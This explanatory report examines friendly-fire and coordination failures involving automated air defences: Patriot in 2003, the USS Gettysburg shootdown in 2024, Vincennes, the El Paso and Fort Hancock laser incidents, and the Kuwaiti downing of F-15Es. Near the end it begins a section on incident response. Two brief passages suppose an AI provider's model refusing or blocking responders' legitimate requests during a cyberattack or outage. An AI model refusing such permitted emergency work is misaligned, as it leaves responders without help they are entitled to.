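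Hawley's 2007 report explains how crews got into that position. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, but crew training never covered the results. After 1991, the Army encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. They practised set routines, and inexperienced people often filled key posts. These conditions made automation bias more likely, and long quiet shifts made it harder to stay alert. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

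The Defense Science Board agreed with much of this. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control. But it listed training as only one part of the third failing, after problems with identification friend or foe (IFF) and the lack of shared information. It also judged that the automatic protocol was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to Iraq, so it called for new software and displays as well as new training.

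The Tornado shootdown is the better example for Hawley's argument. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves and could have waited. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced. The ministry says they were fully trained, but their training covered recognising generic threats, not spotting false alarms. That still supports Hawley if "adequate" training means learning when to doubt the machine.

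When the F/A-18 was shot down, the system was in automatic mode, and the tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten. Better training might have prevented this, but so might a console that warned the director that readying a launcher would fire it. The officers who held fire that night belonged to the same battalion and presumably had similar training, but they had more time.

Hawley himself doubts that training is enough. He is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would involve, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such complex systems reliably. If he is right, the board's case for redesigning the system is stronger.

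### Would a Navy-style command centre have helped?

As one remedy, the Army tested a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post. It was modelled on the combat information centre where crews run the air battle on cruisers with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system. If the test succeeded, the new centre would take over firing decisions. Hawley's 2007 report quotes the reasoning that having two people do the job inside a van was "no longer viable".

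A larger team could divide the work of checking a track's speed, contacting other units and remembering which mode the launchers were in. But White died after a command post reinforced a battery's error, so moving the decision to a command post makes it safer only if the people there have better information.

The comparison can't show that Aegis crews make fewer mistakes, because Hawley's report gives no error rates for either service and a cruiser's crew works in very different conditions from two soldiers on a truck. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Hawley lists this among the warnings that Patriot's human-factors reviewers ignored. Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on friendly aircraft in 2024.

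In his 2017 essay, Hawley instead compares Patriot units with organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work by constantly looking out for errors. He judges that Patriot units fell short of this standard and that Army personnel practices made it hard for them to build expertise. Two of his examples of reliable organisations, nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier decks, come from the Navy, but he does not mention Aegis crews. The third is air traffic control, where the Zurich night shift's failures before the Überlingen collision show that a reputation for reliability does not guarantee it.

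### What changed afterwards

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for every launch. Hawley considers this impractical against many ballistic missiles because there is too little time. Patriots fired no more missiles during the war, and no more ballistic missiles came. If more had come, the restriction could have led to losses. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine earlier missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused coalition casualties or damage.

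The British recommendations included an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure on the Tornado. In 2004, the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying them out. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Army rewrote Patriot's software, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, using scenarios based on the 2003 incidents. Early results were disappointing. In his 2007 report, Hawley describes friendly-fire incidents as "still all-too-frequent" in a test of the new software and the coordination centre. The soldiers had not met their training goals beforehand, so the test was not a fair trial of the new design. But the Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than existing training could provide. These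 problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

Ten years later, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to fire. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right, but the evaluators' earlier finding about training does not depend on his account.

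## Why did the cruiser USS Gettysburg fire on its own side's aircraft in 2024?

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets because they mistook the jets for enemy cruise missiles. Equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was failing, and the sailors on watch did not know it. People elsewhere in the fleet who could have corrected them did not do so in time. Nobody died, but the first missile destroyed an F/A-18F seconds after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another F/A-18F.

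The jets were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman at about 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024. The Navy dates the incident 22 December, the local date in the Red Sea. Gettysburg was defending the carrier strike group (the Truman and its escorts) against missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Navy opened three reviews, one each of the incident, the strike group and the safety lessons, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025). It released the incident investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

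The automation followed programmed rules and involved no learned model. It built the common picture, and people then decided to fire.

### What fed the picture

Sailors in a cruiser's combat information centre watch tracks on their screens, each marked as friendly, hostile or unknown. Several systems contribute to those tracks:

- Aegis, the ship's combat system, lets the crew monitor the airspace much as air traffic controllers do and also handles the weapons, as American Homefront Project (2025) describes it. Its main radar, SPY-1, measures where an object is and how it is moving, but not whose it is.
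- IFF identifies friendly aircraft, now through an encrypted form called Mode 5, the successor to the Mode 4 that Patriot batteries used in 2003.
- Link 16 is a radio data network on which ships and aircraft broadcast their own identity and position.
- The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one set of tracks.
- The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that flies from the carrier, sees much further than a ship's radar can and shares its tracks with the fleet.

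IFF also works as a safety lock. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically queries a target before any launch and cannot fire if a valid Mode 5 reply comes back. The lock does not protect a friendly jet if the reply is lost before it reaches the software.

The identification systems overlap so much that one fault should not matter. An aircraft whose transponder has failed can still identify itself over Link 16. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* also reports that Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, and calls it the most advanced of them in service.

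### The hours before the launch

Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December, four days after the carrier Truman, and commanded the strike group's air and missile defence. The carrier's air wing planned a strike on Yemen for the evening of 21 December without the cruiser's help. The investigation, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), found that members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), an analysis by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, adds that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which fighters would hand targets over to the ships.

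At 18:15 GMT, Gettysburg reported that it had lost Link 16. The strike aircraft took off two minutes later with working links, but the cruiser could not receive the identities they broadcast. The outage lasted until just after 21:00, according to Air Force Times.

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The Hawkeye reported three possible cruise missiles at 18:21 and eight more threats after the strike, so commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to air defence. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore knew the plan had changed, though that alone would not have told him which jets would return late. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

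After the strike aircraft landed, the defensive patrols, the tankers and the Hawkeye were still in the air, but observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on deck. Some radio messages during the return had gone unacknowledged. The jet that Gettysburg destroyed was one of the tankers, and the second jet had refueled from it shortly before.

As these last jets headed home, the watch changed in the combat information centre. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage to avoid harming one of the ship's helicopters, which was coming in to land. The Hawkeye's radar also had a fault.

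Eyer says that one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the crew reduced the radar coverage. If he is right, the ship had correctly identified the jet, lost that identification when the radar lost the track, and then identified the jet as a missile when the radar detected it again. His account needs caution because he wrote before the Navy released the investigation and relied on unnamed sources.

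### Two missiles in under a minute

| Time (GMT) | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks | The cruiser's team has no friendly identity for either |
| 23:24 | The cruiser announces by radio that it is engaging and fires the first missile in self-defence | The first jet has checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew see the launch and assume the target is a drone or a cruise missile |
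| About 40 seconds later | The cruiser fires the second missile | The second jet's crew have seen the first missile explode and realise that this one is aimed at them |
| 23:25 | The strike group's legal officer notices friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" | The group's staff have evidence of a mistake |
| Until about 23:30 | The battle watch captain, who supervises the fight for the admiral, gives no order to stop | Word of possible friendly fire is spreading |

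The sequence combines Shukla's chronology with the one in Air Force Times, which puts both launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, which is slow for a cruise missile. The second was five nautical miles behind it at 5,000 feet. Its pilot used the afterburners to outrun the missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. Nobody had told the helicopter's crew about the engagement. The flash of the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles with light, and they were still close to the ship when it fired the second missile.

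TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Eyer says that a woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or persistently enough to get through. The battle watch captain was silent for almost five minutes, but for most of that time it was already too late to help either of the first two jets. To stop the second launch, someone had to recognise the mistake and get an order through within about 40 seconds of the first. The rest of the silence mainly endangered the third jet and anyone else still in the air.

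### How a failing display can look like a working one

A dead screen would have warned the new watch team. The IFF faults that sailors described to the investigators were intermittent, and they could easily have escaped notice:

- Stale IFF returns stayed on the screen, so the display still had something on it.
- Mode 5 replies did not appear, which made a friendly aircraft look like one that had not answered.
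- IFF data did not match up with the merged tracks from CEC, so a reply could reach the ship without identifying the track that an operator was examining.

According to Shukla, the watch officer's log listed an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the incident. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system after five failures but reported none of them to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every US ship. The outgoing watch had good reason to distrust an unanswered query, but the incoming watch had not been warned about the failures. The investigation found that people wrongly believed that both IFF and Link 16 were working.

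The same blank reply can mean opposite things depending on the state of the equipment. Suppose that 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile approach a ship during an evening. The missile never sends a valid reply, and the only question is how many friendly replies get lost:

| State of the IFF system | Friendly tracks without a reply | Hostile tracks without a reply | Chance that an unanswered track is friendly |
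|---|---|---|---|
| Working (loses 1 reply in 100) | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| Faulty (loses 30 in 100) | 6 | 1 | 86% |

An operator who believes the identification system is working will treat an unanswered query as strong evidence of a missile, even though the fault means the track is probably a friend. The figures behind this comparison are invented, but they show why telling the incoming watch about the fault could have mattered as much as repairing it.

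They also show the danger of the rule Eyer describes, that when the group is under attack, its ships must kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". The rule suits a ship with reliable identification, but it makes friendly aircraft into targets when a ship is losing their replies.

The backups may have shared a weakness. Suppose that IFF, Link 16 and the sensors that recognise an aircraft's radar emissions each miss one friendly jet in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same jet about one time in a thousand. Eyer claims that messages from all three were getting stuck in the same Aegis program, in which case the figure could approach one in ten. Navy officials have confirmed only part of this, telling reporters that a software problem affected IFF across the fleet and not just on cruisers. That is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no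 mechanical failure contributed, unless "mechanical" excludes software.

### Whose fault was it?

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

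There is a good case for holding him responsible. The failures were on his own ship, and the investigation concluded that he had been able to understand and reduce the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch team. According to The Washington Times, several pieces of data should have indicated that the jets were friendly. He was also defending the whole group, so knowing which of its aircraft were still flying was part of his job.

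But the same investigation found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting. It found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to intervene but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a decision until the person in charge responds. It also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

The group's division of authority made this harder. Shukla explains that an officer on the Truman controlled the defensive fighters, while the captain of Gettysburg controlled missile defence. The group worked by "command by negation", a veto mode between people in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. The cruiser announced its first engagement by radio, nobody overruled it, and the missile launched. This was a coordination failure, because the carrier and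 the cruiser acted on incompatible information, and also a command failure, because nobody used the authority to stop the second shot in time.

The crews had also had little practice together. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days because it was short of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea. An official in the strike group told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of integrated training first among the contributing causes, followed by a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group.

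The Navy already has a post that should help ships and aircraft coordinate. Officers who typically have more than ten years' experience on Hawkeyes advise air and missile defence commanders, according to Kowalcyk and Rogers in *Enhancing Naval Combat Readiness*. Even an experienced adviser can do little about a missing flight plan.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more. His admission supports Eyer's earlier complaint that the Navy tends to blame one "sacrificial captain" and leave wider problems alone. The captain's error led to the launch, but the wider problems included using a ship with 11 IFF failures a day to run the group's air defence.

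The Navy has withheld the names of those it held responsible and details of any punishments, so the extent of accountability is unclear. Sources disagree about why Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted investigation does not show whether the Navy fired him.

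### What the Navy fixed

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis since the incident and has introduced 15 training initiatives. Another said the software work had begun but was not complete across the fleet. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to carry lessons from such accidents into training, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The senior officer could not say "with full confidence" that the fixes covered everything that might happen.

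These measure effort. A better test would be how often a valid Mode 5 reply now fails to appear on the right track, and whether crews notice the failure. The $55 million figure covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so it does not show how much was spent on the faults that misled Gettysburg's crew.

The fixes also restricted operations at first. Shukla reports a sharp reduction in flying after the shootdown and tighter rules for missile defence. He thinks that command by negation suits a group whose identification systems all work, and that commanders should have imposed closer control once they knew about the faults. That is sensible, but the strike group's commanders could not have tightened control in response to failures that the cruiser had not reported.

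### A false picture and a misread one

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, made a similar mistake in 1988 with much better data. On 3 July, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The cruiser shot the airliner down about seven minutes later. The rule-based system again supplied the tactical picture, and the captain decided to fire.

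Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, had the cruiser's recordings, which showed an airliner climbing steadily along its normal route and sending a civilian IFF code. Men in the combat information centre nevertheless identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship.

The mistaken identity appears to have started when an operator saw a real military IFF code and linked it to the airliner. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner moved away, and had picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack then led team members to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation.

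A change of track number may have made things worse. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, labelled it 4131. The data link matched the two tracks and kept 4131, and 4474 later went to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. According to an unproven hypothesis from a later reconstruction at the Naval Postgraduate School, someone asked what 4474 was doing and got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, which would explain the reports of a descent.

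Anyone on Vincennes who had compared successive heights for track 4131 would have seen that the aircraft was climbing, but even the most careful crew on Gettysburg could not have seen a friendly reply that the display had dropped. When equipment shows false information, the crew needs it repaired, or at least a warning that it is unreliable. Crews who misread accurate information need a clearer display or better preparation for stress. The Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress after 1988.

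The two cases overlap, however. Gettysburg's team also had evidence that the track was friendly, including its speed, which was slow for a missile. On Vincennes, the system itself created a risk of error by reusing a track number. Fixing how Aegis handled IFF would have helped Gettysburg but probably not Vincennes, where the system had received the airliner's code. On either ship, a sailor with contrary evidence could have prevented the launch by getting the captain to listen.

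## What goes wrong when the people and the machines belong to different organisations?

The admiral in charge of the strike group had the authority to stop Gettysburg's second shot but didn't use it. When the people and machines at an incident belong to different organisations, there may be nobody with that authority.

Suppose the police fly their own drone over the burning warehouse. The fire commander can ask the police pilot to land it, but she can't order him to. He uses a different radio channel, and his drone sends pictures in a format that her tablet can't open. The rules require the police to "coordinate" with the fire service before a flight, which could mean agreeing a plan the day before or sending a text message at take-off.

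American emergency services have a partial remedy called unified command, in which agencies with separate responsibilities agree on shared objectives while each keeps authority over its own people. It works only if each agency knows the others are there. It is also hard to extend to a distant company, such as an AI provider whose rules block requests from another company's responders during a cyberattack.

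### The laser near El Paso

In February 2026, two firings of an anti-drone laser near the Mexican border led to disputes between three parts of the US government. The Pentagon owned the laser, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for air traffic safety. Both times, people made the decision to fire. Officials have not publicly explained what the laser's software contributed to identifying the targets, so neither firing is evidence about learned models.

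The FAA and the Pentagon had been discussing for months whether the anti-drone laser could endanger aircraft. They had scheduled meetings, but Pentagon officials wanted to go ahead sooner, according to CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*. The Pentagon then let CBP use the laser, as Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026) reports. Texas Standard dates the firing to Monday 9 February.

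Late the next evening, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso below 18,000 feet for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours. Airlines cancelled 14 flights. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). The city's mayor complained that nobody had coordinated the closure with the city, the airport or the hospitals.

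The Pentagon and the FAA disagreed about what the law required of them. Mark Ditlevson, a Pentagon official, told senators that his department had to coordinate with the FAA but did not need its approval. He said the two agencies had shared technical data for 14 months and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before the firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that, according to press reports, the notice came only minutes beforehand (Roll Call, *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure*, 2026).

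Duckworth (2026), a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth to three government inspectors general, points out that the same law requires a risk assessment of the effect on the airspace before anyone uses such a weapon. According to the letter, the FAA complained that the Pentagon never supplied the data for one. Duckworth is a Democrat and a fierce critic of the administration, but she quotes the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, who told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

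Ditlevson may well be right that the FAA had no power of approval. But a duty to coordinate does not settle what happens when two agencies still disagree after 14 months of talks. The FAA had no authority over the laser, but it controlled the airspace. Bedford closed the airspace and told officials that it would stay closed until the agencies had settled the safety questions. The closure was in effect the FAA's only veto, and it grounded airliners and air ambulances rather than blocking use of the laser.

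The dispute also had to reach a very senior level before anyone involved had authority over both sides. CBS News reports that the FAA lifted the restrictions within minutes of a discussion in the office of the White House chief of staff.

### The drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, troops shot down a drone they took for a threat near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso. It belonged to CBP, the agency the troops were there to support. CBP had launched it without telling Joint Task Force–Southern Border, the military command in the area, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*.

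In a joint statement, the three agencies acknowledged an engagement with a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace, but did not name its owner or the weapon. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) cites US officials as saying that the drone was CBP's and the weapon was a LOCUST laser, made by AeroVironment. Press reports had identified the same type of laser at El Paso.

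Other details of the two events are still disputed. Early reports include the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), which is an earlier version of its story by Funk and Toropin (2026), as well as *Our heads are exploding*, The Jerusalem Post and the trade site DroneXL (2026).

| Disputed point | Official statements | Press accounts |
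|---|---|---|
| What the laser hit near El Paso | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the agencies had "neutralized" a cartel drone threat | A party balloon (NPR, CBS News), nothing (Associated Press) or, reportedly, four suspected cartel drones (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Whether the FAA told the White House and other agencies before closing the airspace | Not addressed in Duffy's statement | No (CBS News) or yes (Texas Standard) |
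| When troops shot down the CBP drone | The joint statement gives no date | Wednesday 25 February (DefenseScoop, Altman and Newdick) or Thursday 26 February (Funk and Toropin) |
| What kind of drone it was | Not described in the joint statement | Small, according to US officials (Altman and Newdick), or a $30 million aircraft (DroneXL) |
| Whether the FAA knew about the second firing beforehand | Not addressed in the joint statement | Yes, according to one source (DefenseScoop), or only afterwards (DroneXL) |

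The balloon account has the most support, since several outlets reported it from their own sources. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026), a Pentagon news story, later added some indirect support. It describes firings in August as the first time the Army's high-energy laser had defeated cartel-linked drones on the southern border. If that is right, the agencies used some other weapon on any cartel drone they stopped in February. Officials' description of the CBP drone as small is more credible than the $30 million figure, which comes from a single trade site.

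### Three agencies, three links

Three organisations form three pairs, and each pair needs to stay in touch. Near El Paso, CBP and the Pentagon cooperated closely enough to share a laser, but their coordination with the FAA failed. Near Fort Hancock, if DefenseScoop's source is right, the military had coordinated with the FAA, and the failure was between CBP and the military. If agencies repair only the link that failed last time, a failure in another link can still cause the next accident.

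The number of links also grows quickly, because *n* organisations form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Adding the city, the airport and the hospitals to the three agencies raises the total from three to 15.

Organisations need far fewer links when they share a point of contact. After the second firing, the FAA restricted flights around Fort Hancock until 24 June but let air ambulances and rescue aircraft in if they contacted Albuquerque Center, the regional air traffic control centre. The centre then coordinated with the military task force. Pilots had to make only one call, but the relay took time and depended on both agencies answering.

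Somebody also has to check that the channel works. According to Duckworth's letter, a hotline between the control tower at Washington's Reagan airport and military controllers at the Pentagon's helipad had been out of order for years. The fault was discovered only in May 2025, after two Army helicopters had forced an airliner to abort its landing. Four months earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA and the Army had not shared data on earlier close calls there.

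### What the April agreement settled

On 7 and 8 March, the FAA, the military and other agencies tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for several seconds at the body of a retired Boeing 767 and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether its automatic shut-off would stop it from firing. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), defence officials said the laser did no damage to the aircraft part and the shut-off worked. At one point the laser shut down unexpectedly, and the testers found that it had picked up the signal of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away.

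This kind of safeguard works well between organisations. Neither the airliner's crew nor the laser's operator had to know the other was there. The aircraft broadcast a signal that the laser could recognise, and the laser acted on it without waiting for a phone call.

In April, the FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement. FAA (2026) states that the laser's controls are adequate and that it poses no "undue risk to passenger aircraft". This settles the question the agencies disagreed about before El Paso. But they have not released the agreement's text, so it is unclear who prevails if they disagree about the next weapon. The announcement also doesn't address how CBP should warn the military about CBP's own drones. The shut-off would protect a CBP drone only if the drone transmitted a signal that the laser treated as friendly.

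In August, the task force used the laser against three drones over two nights, in support of CBP. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) explains that troops judged the drones hostile because they were supporting activities that threatened American personnel. That is a better test than presence in military airspace alone, but troops can still misread what a drone is doing. The announcement does not describe how the troops ruled out a friendly owner.

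Congress may still get a fuller account of the airport closure. Duckworth asked for a joint investigation in March, and in June a House committee approved two amendments to the annual defence bill. According to a local television report, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026), their sponsor, Representative Gabe Vasquez, expects them to produce a full report on the closure and on how to improve coordination. The amendments still had to pass the full House.

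### Three American jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Unlike the Texas agencies, the two forces belonged to different governments.

US Central Command confirmed the friendly fire incident the same day. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) dates the losses to 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington, or 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. It attributes them to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and adds that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. It does not name the weapon or give a cause.

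"Air defenses" can mean ground-based missiles or fighter jets. Many people first suspected a Patriot battery, according to ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026). The Wall Street Journal then quoted a US official who said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own sources for a similar account, but they said "at least one" F/A-18 was involved. The defence publisher Janes called the claim about a single fighter uncorroborated.

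The physical evidence also suggests that a fighter shot down the jets. One jet appeared to have lost its tail fins, and a former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video that seems to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, although nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic.

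The F/A-18 account is therefore the most likely, but no published investigation has confirmed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cites only CENTCOM's original announcement for the three jets.

### Blaming AI before identifying the weapon

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), a commentary published three days after the shootdown, presented the event as a warning about AI. It mentioned the Wall Street Journal's report but said the consensus pointed to a Patriot. It offered no evidence that a learned model was involved and conceded that the cause might be software, human error or both.

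The choice of weapon matters because a Patriot and a fighter leave different decisions to people:

| Weapon | What the automation does | What people do | What investigators would need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Classifies the track and, in automatic mode, launches unless the crew stops it | Approve or veto the launch | Which mode the crew used and how the software had classified the jets |
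| F/A-18 | Queries IFF, follows the target by radar and points the missile at it | The pilot identifies the target, selects the weapon and pulls the trigger | What the pilot saw, what reply he got and what ground controllers told him |

Even a confirmed Patriot launch would not have shown that AI was to blame, since Patriot batteries following fixed rules destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. It would also be premature to rule out automation as a cause just because a pilot fired the weapon. The commentary was right to ask about identification friend or foe (IFF). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry it, and nobody has explained publicly why it didn't prevent the attack. The American transponders may have been off, the reply may not have reached the Kuwaiti pilot, or he may never have sent the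 query.

The former Air Force pilot explained that a missing friendly reply does not by itself justify firing, and that the pilot should look at the aircraft and fire only if it shows hostile intent. Fear may have made this harder, because Kuwaiti forces were on edge and an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. Visual identification can also fail. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters by eye over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

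A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. He speculated that ground controllers might have guided the pilot who fired towards the wrong aircraft, which would make the incident a coordination failure as well.

### A driverless taxi at the gate

A civilian machine can obstruct responders even when it behaves as its maker intended. Suppose a driverless taxi, steered by a learned model, detects the hoses and stops as a precaution across the warehouse's south gate, so the tanker can't get in.

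The commander can't give the driverless car an order. Her crew has to find the company's phone number, get through, prove that they are firefighters and explain where the car should go. The remote operator may see only what the car's cameras see, and may not know that reversing would take it over a hose. If only the company is allowed to move the car, the tanker has to wait until all of this is done.

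A power cut makes the wait longer. Suppose the traffic lights fail and 60 of the company's cars stop at once. With 12 remote operators each taking three minutes per car, the company clears them in five rounds. The last cars move after 15 minutes, and the average wait is nine minutes. The same problem arises when four drones alert one supervisor at once, but here the fire commander can't see the queue or change its order.

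If the company puts calls from emergency services first, the crew waits at most three minutes for a free operator and three more for the car to move. With a manual control, firefighters could move the car themselves in perhaps a minute. The control would need some protection against thieves and an agreement before the fire about who may use it.

### Identification, a channel or a rule

These cases need different remedies. Each entry below considers whether one remedy, on its own, would probably have prevented the harm:

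| Case | Better identification | Earlier contact | A rule on who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso airspace closure | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| CBP drone near Fort Hancock | Yes | Yes | No |
| F-15Es over Kuwait | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taxi at the gate (invented) | No | Only if the company answers quickly | Yes |

At El Paso, better identification might have spared a balloon, but the FAA would still have objected to the laser. More contact alone probably would not have resolved a dispute that had already lasted months. The agencies needed a rule for when they disagree, such as a ban on firing near an airport until a named official has decided whether the risk is acceptable.

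Near Fort Hancock, the task force already had authority to fire, so another rule about authority would have changed little. The cheapest remedy would have been a message from CBP before take-off. An encrypted identity signal on the drone would be more reliable, because nobody has to remember to call, but only if the laser's crew can receive the signal and can tell when their receiver has failed.

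Some step in identification clearly failed over Kuwait, but investigators would have to establish which one before anyone could choose between a better transponder, a better link to ground controllers and stricter rules for pilots. The last two would also need both governments to agree. The White House could settle the argument over El Paso in a morning, but the United States and Kuwait have no common superior, so before fighting starts their forces have to agree how to identify one another and who may fire.

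## How do automated tools help and hinder responders in computer outages and intrusions?

When a company's own computers fail, its engineers can usually override every machine involved, unlike a fire commander dealing with another company's driverless taxi. But the machines keep acting while the engineers work out what is wrong. Automation can detect a fault or an intruder sooner than people would, but it can also take healthy servers out of service. If the engineers rely on an AI model that another company runs, it may refuse to help.

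### From an alert to a repair

Suppose the payment page of an online shop starts failing at two in the morning. Monitoring software detects the problem and alerts the on-call engineer. She checks the error records and the latest software changes, realises that she needs help and declares an incident. An incident commander then takes charge and, like his counterpart at a fire, decides who works on what but leaves the repairs to others.

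During a large outage, database engineers, network engineers and customer support staff may each be on a separate call. If the network engineers send traffic to a server just as the database engineers restart it, the service goes down again, even though each team made a sensible decision. To prevent this, the commander has to tell each team what the others are doing.

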